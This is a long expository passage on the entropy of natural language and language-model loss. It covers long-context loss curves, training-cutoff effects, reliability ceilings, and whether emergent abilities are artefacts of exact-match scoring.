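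Results from ordinary compression programs cannot rule out an entropy rate of zero. *Regular Hilberg Processes* constructs sources whose total entropy grows much more slowly than their length, and proves that the standard Lempel–Ziv compression method can need orders of magnitude more bits than the entropy. The bits per character eventually approach the true rate, but at any given length a compressor can make such a source look far less predictable than it is.

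### A zero entropy rate and a text of finite length

Even with an entropy rate of zero, actual texts would not be fully predictable. Under Hilberg's original formula, with 1 bit of uncertainty about the next character after 100 characters, the total entropy of a text of n characters would be about 20√n bits. An article of 10,000 characters would contain 2,000 bits, and a novel of a million characters would contain 20,000. The novel would average only 0.02 bits per character, but the chance of guessing the whole text correctly would still be roughly 1 in 2^20,000.

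If uncertainty declined as slowly as in the first invented curve, a rate of zero would make little practical difference. The novel would contain about 630,000 bits, or 0.63 per character. Uncertainty would fall from 0.80 to 0.40 bits only after about 34 billion characters, far more than a book contains. The loss at the available context length therefore matters more for predicting real documents than the limit the loss approaches as context grows indefinitely.

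Even if the average uncertainty per character approached zero over one endless text, it would not necessarily do so across a library, because each new book brings its own subject, people and events. If the books were independent and of limited length, the average would stay above zero however many of them the predictor had read.

### Whether context only identifies topic and style

Scheibner and colleagues discuss a rival explanation, in which longer context helps because each further sentence gives the predictor more evidence about a document's hidden properties, such as its topic and style. Distant words have no direct effect on the next one. In the simplest version, the "bag of words" model, each document's words all come from one of many bags. Once the predictor has identified the bag, more context does not help, and the loss levels off at the uncertainty within the bag. The researchers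 argue that if the loss does not plateau, this uncertainty would have to be less than half a bit per character.

The number of hidden properties affects how quickly the benefit of longer context runs out. *Hilberg Exponents* (2014) explains that if a fixed number of parameters describes a source, the information that one long block gives about the next grows only with the logarithm of the block length. The remaining benefit from further context then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the context length, so it would be about a tenth as large at 10,000 characters as at 1,000. For natural language, one estimate of this information grew as a power law instead. But according to *A Preadapted Universal Switch Distribution for Testing Hilberg's Conjecture* (2013), the method gives only an upper limit on the exponent, so the estimate doesn't prove power-law growth.

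De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, avoids this rapid flattening by assuming many hidden properties, most of which appear only gradually. The Random Language Model is a mathematical model of randomly generated grammars. In the version for whole documents, each grammar rule has a switch whose setting is fixed for the document, and the first use of the rule reveals the setting, which is worth one bit. If p(K) is the number of different rules used in K tokens, the loss in bits per token is

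loss(K) = floor + p(K + 1) − p(K)

The difference p(K + 1) − p(K) is the average number of new rules that the next token uses. Suppose a document has used 100 rules after 1,000 tokens and 101 after 1,010. New rules then appear at 0.1 per token, so the loss is 0.1 bits above the floor. In this model, p(K) grows roughly as K^a, with a less than 1, and the excess loss falls as K^(a−1). For OLMo 2 on C4, the fitted a is 0.363, so ten times as much context cuts the excess loss to about 23% of its earlier value.

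De Giuli read the loss curves off the plots of Scheibner and colleagues and fitted this formula to them. It matches most of them closely, with positive floors:

| Texts | Model | Fitted floor, bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| C4 web pages | OLMo 2 | 0.72 |
| C4 web pages | All four models | 0.71 to 0.84 |
| English Wikipedia | OLMo 2 | 0.69 |
| Poetry | OLMo 2 | 1.20 |

The account can therefore explain a slow decline without assuming that the entropy rate is zero, that distant words are directly linked, or that uncertainty is below half a bit once the hidden properties are known. De Giuli expects the floor to include free choices of wording, such as those between synonyms.

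The fit is weakest at the longest contexts, which matter most for estimating the floor. Over the last fivefold increase in context, the losses of Llama and Qwen3 on C4 continue to fall while the fitted curves are nearly flat. De Giuli also adjusted some fits by hand to match the long contexts. The fitted number of hidden grammar symbols is between 53 and 139, compared with roughly 10,000 estimated from word frequencies. Reducing the information per rule to 0.05 bits removes this discrepancy without worsening the fit, so the curves provide little evidence about the mechanism.

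The fitted floors also depend on how capable these particular models are. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured a loss of 0.60 bits per byte for GLM-4.5-Base on C4, well below all four floors, though memorisation may have lowered that loss.

On C4, the mutual information between distant characters declines slowly as they get farther apart. This is evidence against the simplest version of the topic account, in which one unchanging topic is the only link between distant characters, because their mutual information would then be the same at all large distances. Topics that drift over the course of a page could produce the decline, as could direct links between distant characters.

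### A theory of one bit per character

The measurements above do not explain why English carries around one bit per character. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the amount comes largely from how texts divide into meaningful parts. A story consists of a few main episodes, each made up of smaller events, and so on down to single tokens. The theory represents this structure as a tree in which every part has at most K subdivisions. The researchers suggest that K reflects how many ideas a reader can hold in working memory, and their earlier work on how people remember stories pointed to K = 4.

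The central assumption is that all ways of dividing a part are equally likely. To divide n tokens into K chunks, one places K − 1 dividers at random among them. Some chunks may be empty, and a part stays whole if all its tokens end up in one chunk. The number of possibilities is

Z(n) = (n + K − 1)! / [n! (K − 1)!]

and the entropy of the division is ln Z(n). The entropy of the whole tree is that of the first division plus the average entropy of the trees below it.

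For three tokens and K = 2, the single divider has four possible positions, which gives ln 4 = 1.39 nats. Two of them leave a pair of tokens to divide. A pair has three possible divisions, so it adds ln 3 = 1.10 nats half of the time, or 0.55 nats on average. The total is 1.39 + 0.55 = 1.94 nats. For long texts, the total grows in proportion to length, at a rate that depends only on K. At K = 4, the rate is about 2.5 nats per token.

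Zhong and colleagues compared this with Llama-3.3-70B's loss of 2.56 nats per token on 925 stories from Reddit. At four characters per token, that is 0.92 bits per character.

They also had language models repeatedly divide the stories into meaningful chunks, and compared the chunk sizes with the theory. On a sample of 50 stories, K = 4 fitted best, with a divergence of 0.054 from the predicted distribution, compared with 0.121 for K = 3 and 0.111 for K = 5. Dividing the same stories at random gave 0.031, so 0.054 is fairly close to the best that texts of this length allow.

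The K that best fit the chunk sizes was 2 for children's stories written by AI, 3 for children's stories written by people and 6 for modern poetry. The measured losses rose in the same order and were close to the theoretical rates. This is a real test of the theory because the researchers didn't use the losses to choose K. But it covers only four kinds of text, with 50 texts for each of the three above.

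The numerical agreement is hard to interpret, because a tree records where the divisions fall but not which words the text contains. If the text determines the tree, the entropy of the text equals the entropy of the tree plus the uncertainty about the words that remains once the tree is known. A tree entropy of 2.5 nats out of at most 2.56 would leave almost nothing for the choice of words. But a writer can change a character's name or the colour of a coat without moving any of the divisions. Real trees are therefore probably much more predictable than random ones, even though their chunk sizes are similar. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the theory leaves out word choice, grammar and knowledge of the world, and that small chunks that don't fit the theory could change the entropy rate considerably.

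The result also depends on treating tokens as the smallest parts. The theory gives a rate of 2.5 nats per smallest part, whatever that part is. If the text were divided down to single letters with the same K, the theory would give 2.5 nats per letter, or 3.6 bits, about four times the measured value. Stopping at words or tokens is reasonable for a theory about meaning, but the prediction of one bit per character depends on both K and the length of a token, about four characters, which the theory does not explain.

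## Information that the preceding text does not contain

A longer context helps only if the earlier text contains information about the next token. Some of what determines that token is not in the earlier text. The token may depend on an event after the model's training cutoff, the date after which no text entered its training data, or on a fact that the writer knows but has not yet mentioned. The writer may also have picked one of several equally good words. A larger model with the same training data and input cannot remove the resulting errors.

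### A match report with a missing score

Suppose that a headline names United as the winner of a football match and Rovers as the loser, and that the report begins "United beat Rovers 2–1". Suppose also that eight scores are equally likely, and that writers use "beat" and "defeated" equally often, whatever the score. Even a perfect predictor then has a loss of 1 bit on the verb and log₂ 8 = 3 bits on the score, for a total of 4 bits. If the context also includes a live scoreboard, the loss on the score falls to zero, but the loss on the verb is still 1 bit.

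If United appointed its manager last month, her name is almost certain to follow "United's new manager" in this month's reports. A model with an earlier training cutoff might give her name a probability of 1 in 1,000, for a loss of about 10 bits. Most of that loss is KL divergence between current usage and the model's predictions, whereas the loss on the score and the verb is conditional entropy. Newer training data can remove the divergence, but a larger model trained on the old data would still have it.

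### Events after the training cutoff

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues measured this error in *Mind the Gap* (2021) by training pairs of models on equal amounts of text from different dates. In each pair, one model's training text ended in September 2017, while the control's also included documents from 2018 and 2019. Both models had 287 million parameters and predicted the same 24,000 test documents, 1,000 from each month of 2018 and 2019, none of which were in the control's training data. The last column below gives the published perplexities converted to loss.

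| Test documents | Control's training documents from 2018–2019 | Perplexity of control | Perplexity of older model | Increase in loss, nats per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public news collection | 6.3% | 21.11 | 22.45 | 0.06 |
| Scientific abstracts | 14.5% | 21.38 | 23.07 | 0.08 |
| Larger news collection | 34.8% | 18.38 | 21.33 | 0.15 |

The older model's perplexity was 6% to 16% higher, which corresponds to a loss 2% to 5% higher. At roughly six bytes per word, the largest increase in loss is about 0.04 bits per byte. That is more than half the reduction that the size formula from the July 2026 test predicts when a model grows from 10 billion to 100 billion parameters.

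These figures probably overstate what an up-to-date model would gain, because the control was trained on articles about later events. For an article from January 2018, its training data included articles about the rest of that year and the next.

The older model fell further behind the control with each month after its cutoff. Its predictions of proper nouns and numbers worsened fastest, and it predicted political names such as "Bolsonaro" and "Khashoggi" especially poorly. Its predictions also worsened faster on articles about politics and sport than on articles about lifestyle.

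Lazaridou and colleagues also trained a model with 60% more parameters on the older text. Its perplexity was 5.5% lower, but it became outdated at about the same rate. By late 2019, the smaller control predicted news better than this larger model.

FreshBench, a later test of published models, gives less consistent results. In *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared each model's bits per character on BBC news from the six months before its release and from up to a year afterwards. The average change for each model ranged from a fall of 3.0% to a rise of 5.6%. Of the 31 models, 17 improved and 14 got worse.

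This does not mean that most models can predict news from after their cutoff as well as older news. The comparison starts at the release date, so the earlier period may already include months after the cutoff. The comparison also had no control model to show whether the news itself had become easier or harder to predict. Three versions of Llama 2, released together, all scored 7% to 8% lower three months after release and about 3% higher after six months. The models had not changed in between, so the swings probably came from the articles. Each sample contained only 50 articles.

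Questions about events show a clearer effect. Zhu and colleagues collected 2,769 questions from a forecasting website, such as what a president's approval rating would be on a given date. Accuracy fell after release for all but one of 34 models. GPT-4o's accuracy, for example, fell from 62% to 39%. The training data may have contained the answers to questions settled before the cutoff, but the model had to forecast the answers to later ones. This difference affects average loss less because most words in a news article do not depend on recent events.

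A measurement from October 2026 corrects for the difficulty of each year's text. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on web pages from each year, using about 8.2 billion tokens per model. They did this for three collections, the longest of which covers 2013 to 2025. If L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on year s, the excess loss is

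ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Subtracting L(t, t) removes the loss that a model trained on text from the test year would also have. In all three collections, the excess loss grew smoothly with the number of years between training and test text. It grew more when the test text was the later of the two. A likely reason is that pages can discuss earlier events but not later ones.

Some of this excess loss comes from a change in which websites were collected, rather than from new events. The pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, which began to cover more websites in 2017. The number of distinct sites doubled in one collection and roughly tripled in the other two. A model trained on earlier pages would therefore have a higher loss on later ones even if nothing new had happened. There is also an error in the opposite direction, because a page collected in one year may have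 been online for many years. Pages collected in different years are therefore more alike than the text written in those years.

*Lüshi-1840* (2026) gives another example of a misleading rise in loss. It tests a model of classical Chinese, whose training text ends in 1840, on histories that describe events year by year. It divides the loss by a modern model's loss to allow for differences in difficulty. This ratio was also higher for events after 1840 than for those up to 1820 in other models of older text, even when their training text did not end in 1840. It rose by 9% for a model whose training collection contained the test work. A model can therefore do worse on later events for reasons other than a cutoff, perhaps because the vocabulary or style changes.

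Further training can remove part of the error. Lazaridou and colleagues had their older model continue learning from the test documents in date order. Its perplexity on scientific abstracts fell from 23.07 to 20.98, below the control's 21.38. On the two news collections, perplexity fell only from 22.45 to 22.17 and from 21.33 to 20.72. The updates also made the model worse at predicting older text. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) reduced such forgetting by mixing old pages into each update. Its 3-billion-parameter model, updated with 114 successive web crawls, nearly matched the loss of models retrained from scratch about every two years, with 2.6 times less computation.

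When Tan and colleagues used text from July 2026 to avoid memorisation, they also added some of this error to their measurements, probably more for models with earlier cutoffs.

### Facts that the text omits

The live scoreboard works without further training because the missing fact is in the model's context. Retrieval-augmented generation works the same way. A program searches a database for documents relevant to the input and adds them to the context.

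Lazaridou and colleagues measured how much it helps a model to have an unfamiliar word in its context. They selected 287 words that were common in the 2018–2019 news but absent from the older training text or at least five times rarer there. One was "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning. They then compared the first and second mentions of these words within an article:

| Mention of the word | Perplexity | Average cost in bits |
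|---|---|---|
| First | 695 | 9.4 |
| Second, with the first still in the context | 76 | 6.2 |
| Second, with the first outside the context | 2,719 | 11.4 |

Having the first mention in the context appears to reduce the prediction error on the second by at least 3 bits, because the model can copy the word. A retrieved document that contained the word could help in the same way. The benefit looks larger than it is in the last row, since a word that returns only after such a long gap is probably less central to the article and harder to predict at any point. Even when the model can copy the word, the prediction error on the second mention is still 6.2 bits, because the model must also predict when the writer will use the word again.

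Question answering gives more direct evidence that a document can make up for missing training data. Lazaridou and colleagues gave two models 10,000 questions about news articles from 2009, each with the relevant article. One model's training news ended in 2008 and the other's at the end of 2009. Both scored 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures word overlap with the correct answer. In a separate test, models answered questions about who held government posts in 2019 without any documents, and accuracy fell substantially the earlier their training text ended. The two tests used different questions, and neither measured loss, but the first shows that a year of missing news need not matter if the relevant article is in the context.

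Retrieved information is less useful if it is unreliable. Suppose the scoreboard is wrong one time in ten, and the other seven scores are then equally likely. Even a perfect predictor would have an average loss of 0.75 bits on the score. A model that gave the displayed score a probability of 99% instead of 90% would have an average loss of 0.96 bits. Retrieval therefore lowers the loss most when the model accurately estimates how reliable the retrieved information is.

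### Free choice of wording

People's answers in cloze tasks show how many continuations of a sentence seem natural. In the earlier example, "There are now rumblings that", only six of 39 people gave the most common answer. If writers chose the next word in the same proportions, no word would have a probability above 6/39, or 15%. Even a predictor that assigned exactly these probabilities would then have an error of at least log₂(39/6) = 2.7 bits, whichever word came next.

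This variation is not all free choice of wording, because people may also have different events in mind. Suppose that 40% of people continue "On Saturday, United" with "beat", 40% with "defeated" and 20% with "lost". The entropy of the answers is 1.52 bits, which consists of two parts:

- 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether United won
- 0.80 bits of uncertainty about the wording, which is 1 bit in the 80% of cases where they did

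Knowing the score would remove the 0.72 bits of uncertainty but not the 0.80 bits. If writers used "thrashed" only for large victories, the score would also help predict the verb, so the choice of verb can convey facts too.

Answers from many people also exaggerate how unpredictable each person is. If half of all football reporters always write "beat" and the other half always write "defeated", the group's answers are evenly split, but a predictor that has learned one reporter's habits from a longer context can predict that reporter's verb without error.

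*The human unlikeness of neural language models in next-word prediction* (Jacobs and McCarthy, 2020) compared three language models' predictions with a public set of people's next-word guesses. The predictions were close to people's answers, but the models gave too little probability to the words people guessed, especially content words such as nouns and verbs.

This does not show that the models were poor predictors of text, because people who may give only one answer tend to choose the word they consider most likely. If writers continue a sentence with "tea" half of the time, 80% of people might guess "tea". A model that gave "tea" a probability of 50% would underestimate how often people guess it but match how often writers use it. Raising that probability to 80% would match the guesses but increase the model's loss on real text. Cloze answers are therefore good evidence that several continuations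 are possible, but less reliable evidence of how often writers use each one.

### Majumdar's reliability ceiling

Majumdar turns the distinction between missing facts and free choice into a formal limit. Let X be the input, Y the text the model should produce, H(Y) the uncertainty about Y without the input, and I(X; Y) the mutual information between X and Y. He defines the reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty that the input resolves:

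R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

The rest, 1 − R*, consists of a resolvable gap, which further context could close, and a subjective gap, which no context could close. In the match report, suppose that there are 16 equally likely pairs of winner and loser before anyone reads the headline. The opening sentence then contains 8 bits of uncertainty:

| Part of the sentence | Uncertainty | What resolves it | Share of the total |
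|---|---|---|---|
| Winner and loser | 4 bits | The headline, which is the input | Ceiling: 0.500 |
| Score | 3 bits | A scoreboard | Resolvable gap: 0.375 |
| "Beat" or "defeated" | 1 bit | Nothing | Subjective gap: 0.125 |

Adding the scoreboard to the input raises the ceiling from 0.5 to 0.875.

The proof that no model can exceed the ceiling uses the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. It states that no calculation on X can produce more information about Y than X already contains. The model computes its output Ŷ from X, possibly with some random choices that have no connection to Y, so

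I(Ŷ; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Dividing both sides by H(Y) gives the ceiling. The argument applies to any architecture and any size, and it seems sound.

The ceiling R* differs from the highest possible accuracy in the ordinary sense. With only the headline, R* is 0.5, but the best possible guess at the whole sentence is right just 1 time in 16. With the scoreboard, R* is 0.875 and the best guess is right half the time. R* also depends on how much of the output is easy to predict. If the report had to repeat 12 more bits from the headline, the ceiling without the scoreboard would rise from 4/8 to 16/20, or 0.8, but the sentence would still contain 4 bits that the model could not know.

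### What counts as context

The division between the resolvable and subjective gaps is less certain than the ceiling itself. If the newspaper's style guide requires "defeated", adding the guide to the input removes the last bit of uncertainty. The subjective gap then becomes resolvable, even though the sentence and its writer are the same. The choice of a verb could be a style preference, which Majumdar counts as resolvable, or a matter of taste, which he counts as subjective.

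He proves that extra context can raise the ceiling by at most the resolvable gap, but he assumes that the extra context gives information about the output only through the resolvable information. The conclusion that context cannot close the subjective gap therefore follows from how he separates the two gaps, and does not help to decide how to separate them in a real text.

The two gaps also add up to 1 − R* only if the input and all the missing context together determine every word. Otherwise the chain rule for entropy leaves a further term:

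1 − R* = resolvable gap + subjective gap + H(Y | X, C) / H(Y)

Here C is all the missing context, and the last term is the uncertainty that remains when C is known. If a writer in effect tosses a coin to choose between "beat" and "defeated", the choice adds one bit to the last term unless C includes the result of the toss.

Events after the training cutoff do not fit the scheme easily either. Majumdar treats missing world knowledge as part of the context that a factual question lacks. But the question "Who was prime minister of New Zealand in January 2018?" has only one right answer even without more context, so the ceiling is 1. A model with a cutoff in September 2017 could still get it wrong, because Jacinda Ardern took office later that year. The ceiling describes the task, so it is the same whether or not the training data contain the answer.

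### High entropy and useful output

A model can be useful even when the ceiling for exact wording is low. Majumdar makes this point about code. Programs with different variable names and layouts can meet the same specification, so the exact tokens have high entropy. But if every program that passes the tests counts as correct, the ceiling is 1. Similarly, if "beat" and "defeated" count as the same answer in the match report, only 7 bits of uncertainty matter, and the headline and scoreboard resolve them all.

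As evidence that ceilings differ between tasks, Majumdar compares benchmarks on which the best models score nearly equally, judged by the gap between the first and fifth highest scores. On maths benchmarks of this kind, the top scores are almost perfect. Nearly all the writing benchmarks also have closely matched top scores, but most of those scores are well below the maximum.

He suggests that the writing benchmarks lack context that no one could supply. Scores could also level off because graders rarely give full marks, or because current models share the same weaknesses. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to give the models more information about what the graders want and see whether their scores rise.

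## Edit distance between predicted and actual text

Loss falls smoothly as language models grow, but scores on particular tasks sometimes jump. In three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80% (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*). *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

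*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from researchers' choice of metric. Exact match gives no credit for an answer with one wrong token, so a model can improve for a long time before its score rises. Edit distance gives partial credit, and it improved smoothly on the paper's arithmetic tasks.

### How exact match hides gradual progress

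Suppose that an answer has L tokens and that a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

exact match = p^L

expected number of wrong tokens = L(1 − p)

Schaeffer and colleagues use the second formula as an approximation of edit distance, ignoring answers that are too long or too short. For an answer of ten tokens, the formulas give:

| Accuracy per token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
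|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

When accuracy over ten predictions rises from 0.50 to 0.70, the average number of errors falls from five to three, but exact match stays close to zero. Exact match rises by 55 percentage points when accuracy goes from 0.90 to 0.99, although this removes only 0.9 errors on average.

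A token's loss is −ln p, so exact match on an answer of L tokens equals exp(−L × loss). If the loss on a ten-token answer falls from 0.5 to 0.05 nats per token, exact match rises from 0.7% to 61%. Exact match can therefore stay flat over many model sizes and then rise steeply, even when loss follows a smooth power law.

Small tests make the rise look even more sudden. A model with an accuracy of 0.50 per token would answer about one question in 1,000 correctly. On a test of 100 questions, it would score zero about nine times out of ten, the same as a model with no ability.

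### Arithmetic with GPT-3

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Each prompt included two worked examples. When the answers had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy showed the familiar jump with model size. The jump disappeared when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance. Additional test questions showed that even the smaller models did better than chance under exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts.

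"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found a similar pattern in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under exact match or under a multiple-choice score that depends only on whether the model gives the right option the highest probability. For Google's LaMDA models, the sudden jumps in score on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

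Schaeffer and colleagues also created a jump on purpose. They trained networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as size increased. When they counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They conclude that some claimed emergent abilities are products of the analysis, but they don't rule out that others are real.

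The arithmetic experiment has only four data points, and its two largest models differ in size by a factor of 26, so it cannot show whether performance rises gradually or abruptly between them. Berti and colleagues also find the edit-distance curves irregular. They object that the plots with more test data use a logarithmic scale for accuracy, which makes a rise from 10% to nearly 100% look modest.

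### Translation and other counterexamples

Schaeffer and colleagues did not test translation, which critics cite as a counterexample. Berti and colleagues report sharp improvements under partial-credit scores in French–English translation and in writing words in the phonetic alphabet. Jacob Steinhardt had already pointed out the jump in French–English translation, measured by the BLEU score.

BLEU gives partial credit, but not in proportion to the number of correct words. It calculates what share of the one-word, two-word, three-word and four-word sequences in a translation also occur in a reference translation, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. If each word is right with probability p, independently of the others, the shares are roughly p, p², p³ and p⁴, and their geometric mean is p^2.5. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, BLEU rises from 0.18 to 0.77. A jump in BLEU is therefore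 weak evidence against Schaeffer and colleagues' argument. Their simulations also show that BLEU changes sharply when the error rate changes slightly.

The phonetic-alphabet task is a better counterexample. Jason Wei, the lead author of the paper that defined emergent abilities, replied to the critics in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He points out that the loss itself bends sharply on this task. The choice between exact match and edit distance cannot explain that bend.

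A more basic problem is that edit distance may not measure the ability in question. Berti and colleagues give the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. If each digit is a token, the answer 2724 is one edit away from correct, even though it is off by 7,000. Conversely, if the right answer is 10000, then 9999 is off by only 1 but takes five edits to correct.

Wei adds that partial credit often doesn't matter, since someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, not 37. He thinks a smoothly improving score would be very valuable if it could predict exact-match accuracy in larger models, but says he has seen no substantial evidence that any score can.

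### When edit distance does not predict exact match

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, compared exact match and edit distance on a task in which models must rearrange scrambled letters into a word. Exact match jumped, while edit distance improved steadily among the weaker models and then went flat. Except in the models trained with the least computation, the average edit distances for easy, medium and hard words were close together, and hard words sometimes had the better score. Across the models, edit distance was only weakly related to exact match.

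The formulas for independent errors cannot explain this, because they allow exact match to change only if the expected number of errors changes too. The link breaks if errors cluster. Suppose that three models each make an average of one error per ten-token answer:

| Pattern of errors | Average wrong tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one error in every answer | 1 | 0% |
| Independent errors, 10% per token | 1 | 35% |
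| All ten tokens wrong in 10% of answers, none in the rest | 1 | 90% |

Exact match can therefore rise from 0% to 90% while the average edit distance stays the same. Unscrambling probably produces clustered errors, since a model that fails to find the word is unlikely to get most of the letters in the right places.

Edit distance can also rank wrong answers strangely. If the right answer is "listen", "listed" is one character edit away, although it contains a letter that was not in the puzzle. "Silent" contains exactly the right letters but is four edits away. Counting edits in tokens instead of characters makes the scale coarser, because a short word may be a single token.

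Wu and Lo's alternative measure combines similarity of meaning with a check on the letters. It separated easy words from hard ones but was also a poor guide to exact match, and they describe their analysis as preliminary. Schaeffer and colleagues had already acknowledged that the best score depends on what people want from a model. That is a fair reply to the complaint that edit distance is a poor measure of success, but it does not explain why exact match rose while edit distance stayed flat, so their mechanism seems incomplete for this task.

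Wu and Lo scored 56 models on multiple-choice questions by the probability they gave to the right option. Although this score is continuous, it still rose sharply on arithmetic and on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, beyond a certain amount of training computation. Before the rise, performance on easy questions improved and then worsened as models grew, while performance on hard questions worsened and then improved. These trends roughly cancelled out, so the average stayed flat.

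One hard question is what the second law of thermodynamics tells us "heat doesn't flow from". Small models gave the correct option, "cold to hot without external energy", an average probability of only 18%. They gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct without the "doesn't". Somewhat larger models may do worse on such questions because they learn the fact before they learn to handle the negation.

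Wu and Lo fitted easy and hard questions separately and predicted the rise in MMLU accuracy from the results of models below the threshold. Wei had asked for this kind of evidence, but Wu and Lo located the threshold from the results of larger models, which a real forecaster would not have.

### Jumps that remain under smooth scores

Berti and colleagues review several later studies that found jumps without using exact match. Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 200 to 250 small models of each size on artificial tasks such as counting, with different random starting values. Near the critical size, some runs succeeded and others failed, with few in between, and the share that succeeded rose smoothly with size. A series with only one model per size could therefore show either a jump or a gradual improvement, depending on which runs succeeded. In a related experiment on MMLU, the runs still fell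 into separate groups when the researchers measured loss.

Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and found that models abruptly began to learn the facts once the models were large enough. The change also appeared in the loss on held-out text. But Sun and Wang (2025) analysed thousands of published models on twelve benchmarks and found only gradual changes. The results may be compatible, because a curve fitted to many different models can smooth out jumps that happen at different sizes.

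Exact match can thus create the appearance of a jump, but it does not account for every jump that researchers have found.

### The errors of a perfect predictor

A perfect model would have an edit distance of zero on arithmetic, because each question has one right answer. In open-ended text, even a predictor that knows the true probabilities makes errors. Suppose that three tokens can come next, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. There are two obvious ways to choose one:

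- Always choosing the likeliest token is wrong 1 − 0.5 = 50% of the time.
- Sampling a token according to the probabilities is right with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, so it is wrong 62% of the time.

Over ten such positions, the expected numbers of wrong tokens are 5 and 6.2. A better model cannot lower these numbers, just as it cannot lower the loss at such a position below the entropy of 1.49 bits.

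Sampling has the higher error rate even though it uses each token exactly as often as writers do. Always choosing the most likely token produces fewer errors but never produces the other two tokens, which writers choose half the time. A lower edit distance therefore does not mean a model's text is more like human writing.

Edit distance can also stop improving while loss is still falling. Once a model ranks the most likely token first, as even the overconfident predictor in the "tea" example did, better probabilities for the other tokens don't make its top guess correct more often.

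### What happens after the first difference

The error rates above assume that the predictor predicts each token from the real text before it, which is also how researchers measure loss. A model that writes freely predicts from its own earlier output instead. Suppose the real match report begins "United beat Rovers 2–1" and the model writes "United beat Rovers 4–0". The real report might go on to describe a late winning goal, while the model describes an easy victory to fit the score it wrote.

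If a model matches the real text at each token with probability a, independently of the other tokens, the first difference comes on average at token 1/(1 − a). GPT-3's best guess was right for 56% of tokens in the contest with human players, which puts the first difference at the second or third token. At 90% it would come at the tenth token, and at 95% at the twentieth. Halving the error rate from 10% to 5% therefore adds only about ten matching tokens to a continuation of 1,000 before the texts diverge. Most of the edit distance comes from the text after that point, where the model and the real author have in effect written different articles on the same subject.

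Differences in length are less of a problem for edit distance. To calculate it, a program compares the first tokens of the two texts. If they are the same, it removes both without counting an edit. Otherwise it tries a deletion, an insertion and a substitution, calculates the distance between the remaining texts in each case, and keeps the option with the fewest total edits. An extra word near the start therefore counts as only one edit, even though it shifts every word after it.

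Paraphrases still get poor scores. Suppose that the real sentence is "The match was cancelled because of heavy rain". The table shows the edit distance of three alternatives, counted in words:

| Alternative | Edits | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain forced them to call the game off | 9 | Yes |
| The match was cancelled because of heavy snow | 1 | No |
| The match was not cancelled because of heavy rain | 1 | No |

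The paraphrase has as high an edit distance from the original as a nine-word sentence that shares no words with it. A model that predicts the right facts in different words can therefore score worse than one that matches the style but gets the facts wrong.

None of the studies in this section measured the edit distance between models' continuations and real prose across a range of model sizes. Schaeffer and colleagues used arithmetic, and Wu and Lo used single words. The reasoning above suggests that, as models grow, the distance would fall and then level off above zero for short continuations and change little for long ones, but this remains a prediction.

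### Whether errors compound exponentially

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) rejects the common argument, which it attributes to the AI researcher Yann LeCun and others, that language models must fail on long outputs. The argument is that if each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, an output of 100 tokens is entirely correct with probability 0.99^100, or 37%, and an output of 1,000 tokens with probability 0.004%. The paper points out that models now write coherent texts of several pages and often correct their own mistakes along the way.

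Whether the argument holds depends on what counts as correct. The chance of reproducing a particular text does fall exponentially with length, even for a perfect predictor if the entropy rate is positive. At Gemma-4-31B's losses on the July 2026 texts, the chance of sampling the exact next 100 tokens is typically about 1 in 2^320 for fiction and 1 in 2^85 for C++. But a different wording is not a mistake, so these figures don't measure how quickly the quality of a text declines.

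For quality, Arbuzov and colleagues distinguish between key tokens, which depend on distant context or general knowledge, and all the others, which grammar and the nearby text largely determine. If k of the n tokens are key tokens, the probability of a correct output is roughly

(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where e_key and e_non are the two error rates. They cite a study in which only about 9% of tokens depended strongly on distant context. They also expect e_non to approach zero as context accumulates.

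Dividing the tokens into two groups does not by itself remove the exponential decay. What matters is how the number of key tokens grows with the length of the text. In the following calculation, 1% of key tokens are wrong, the other tokens are always right, and a text of 1,000 tokens has 90 key tokens:

| Growth in the number of key tokens | Correct at 1,000 tokens | Correct at 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
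| Always 9% of the text | 40% | 0.01% |
| In proportion to √n | 40% | 6% |
| In proportion to log n | 40% | 30% |
| None beyond 90 | 40% | 40% |

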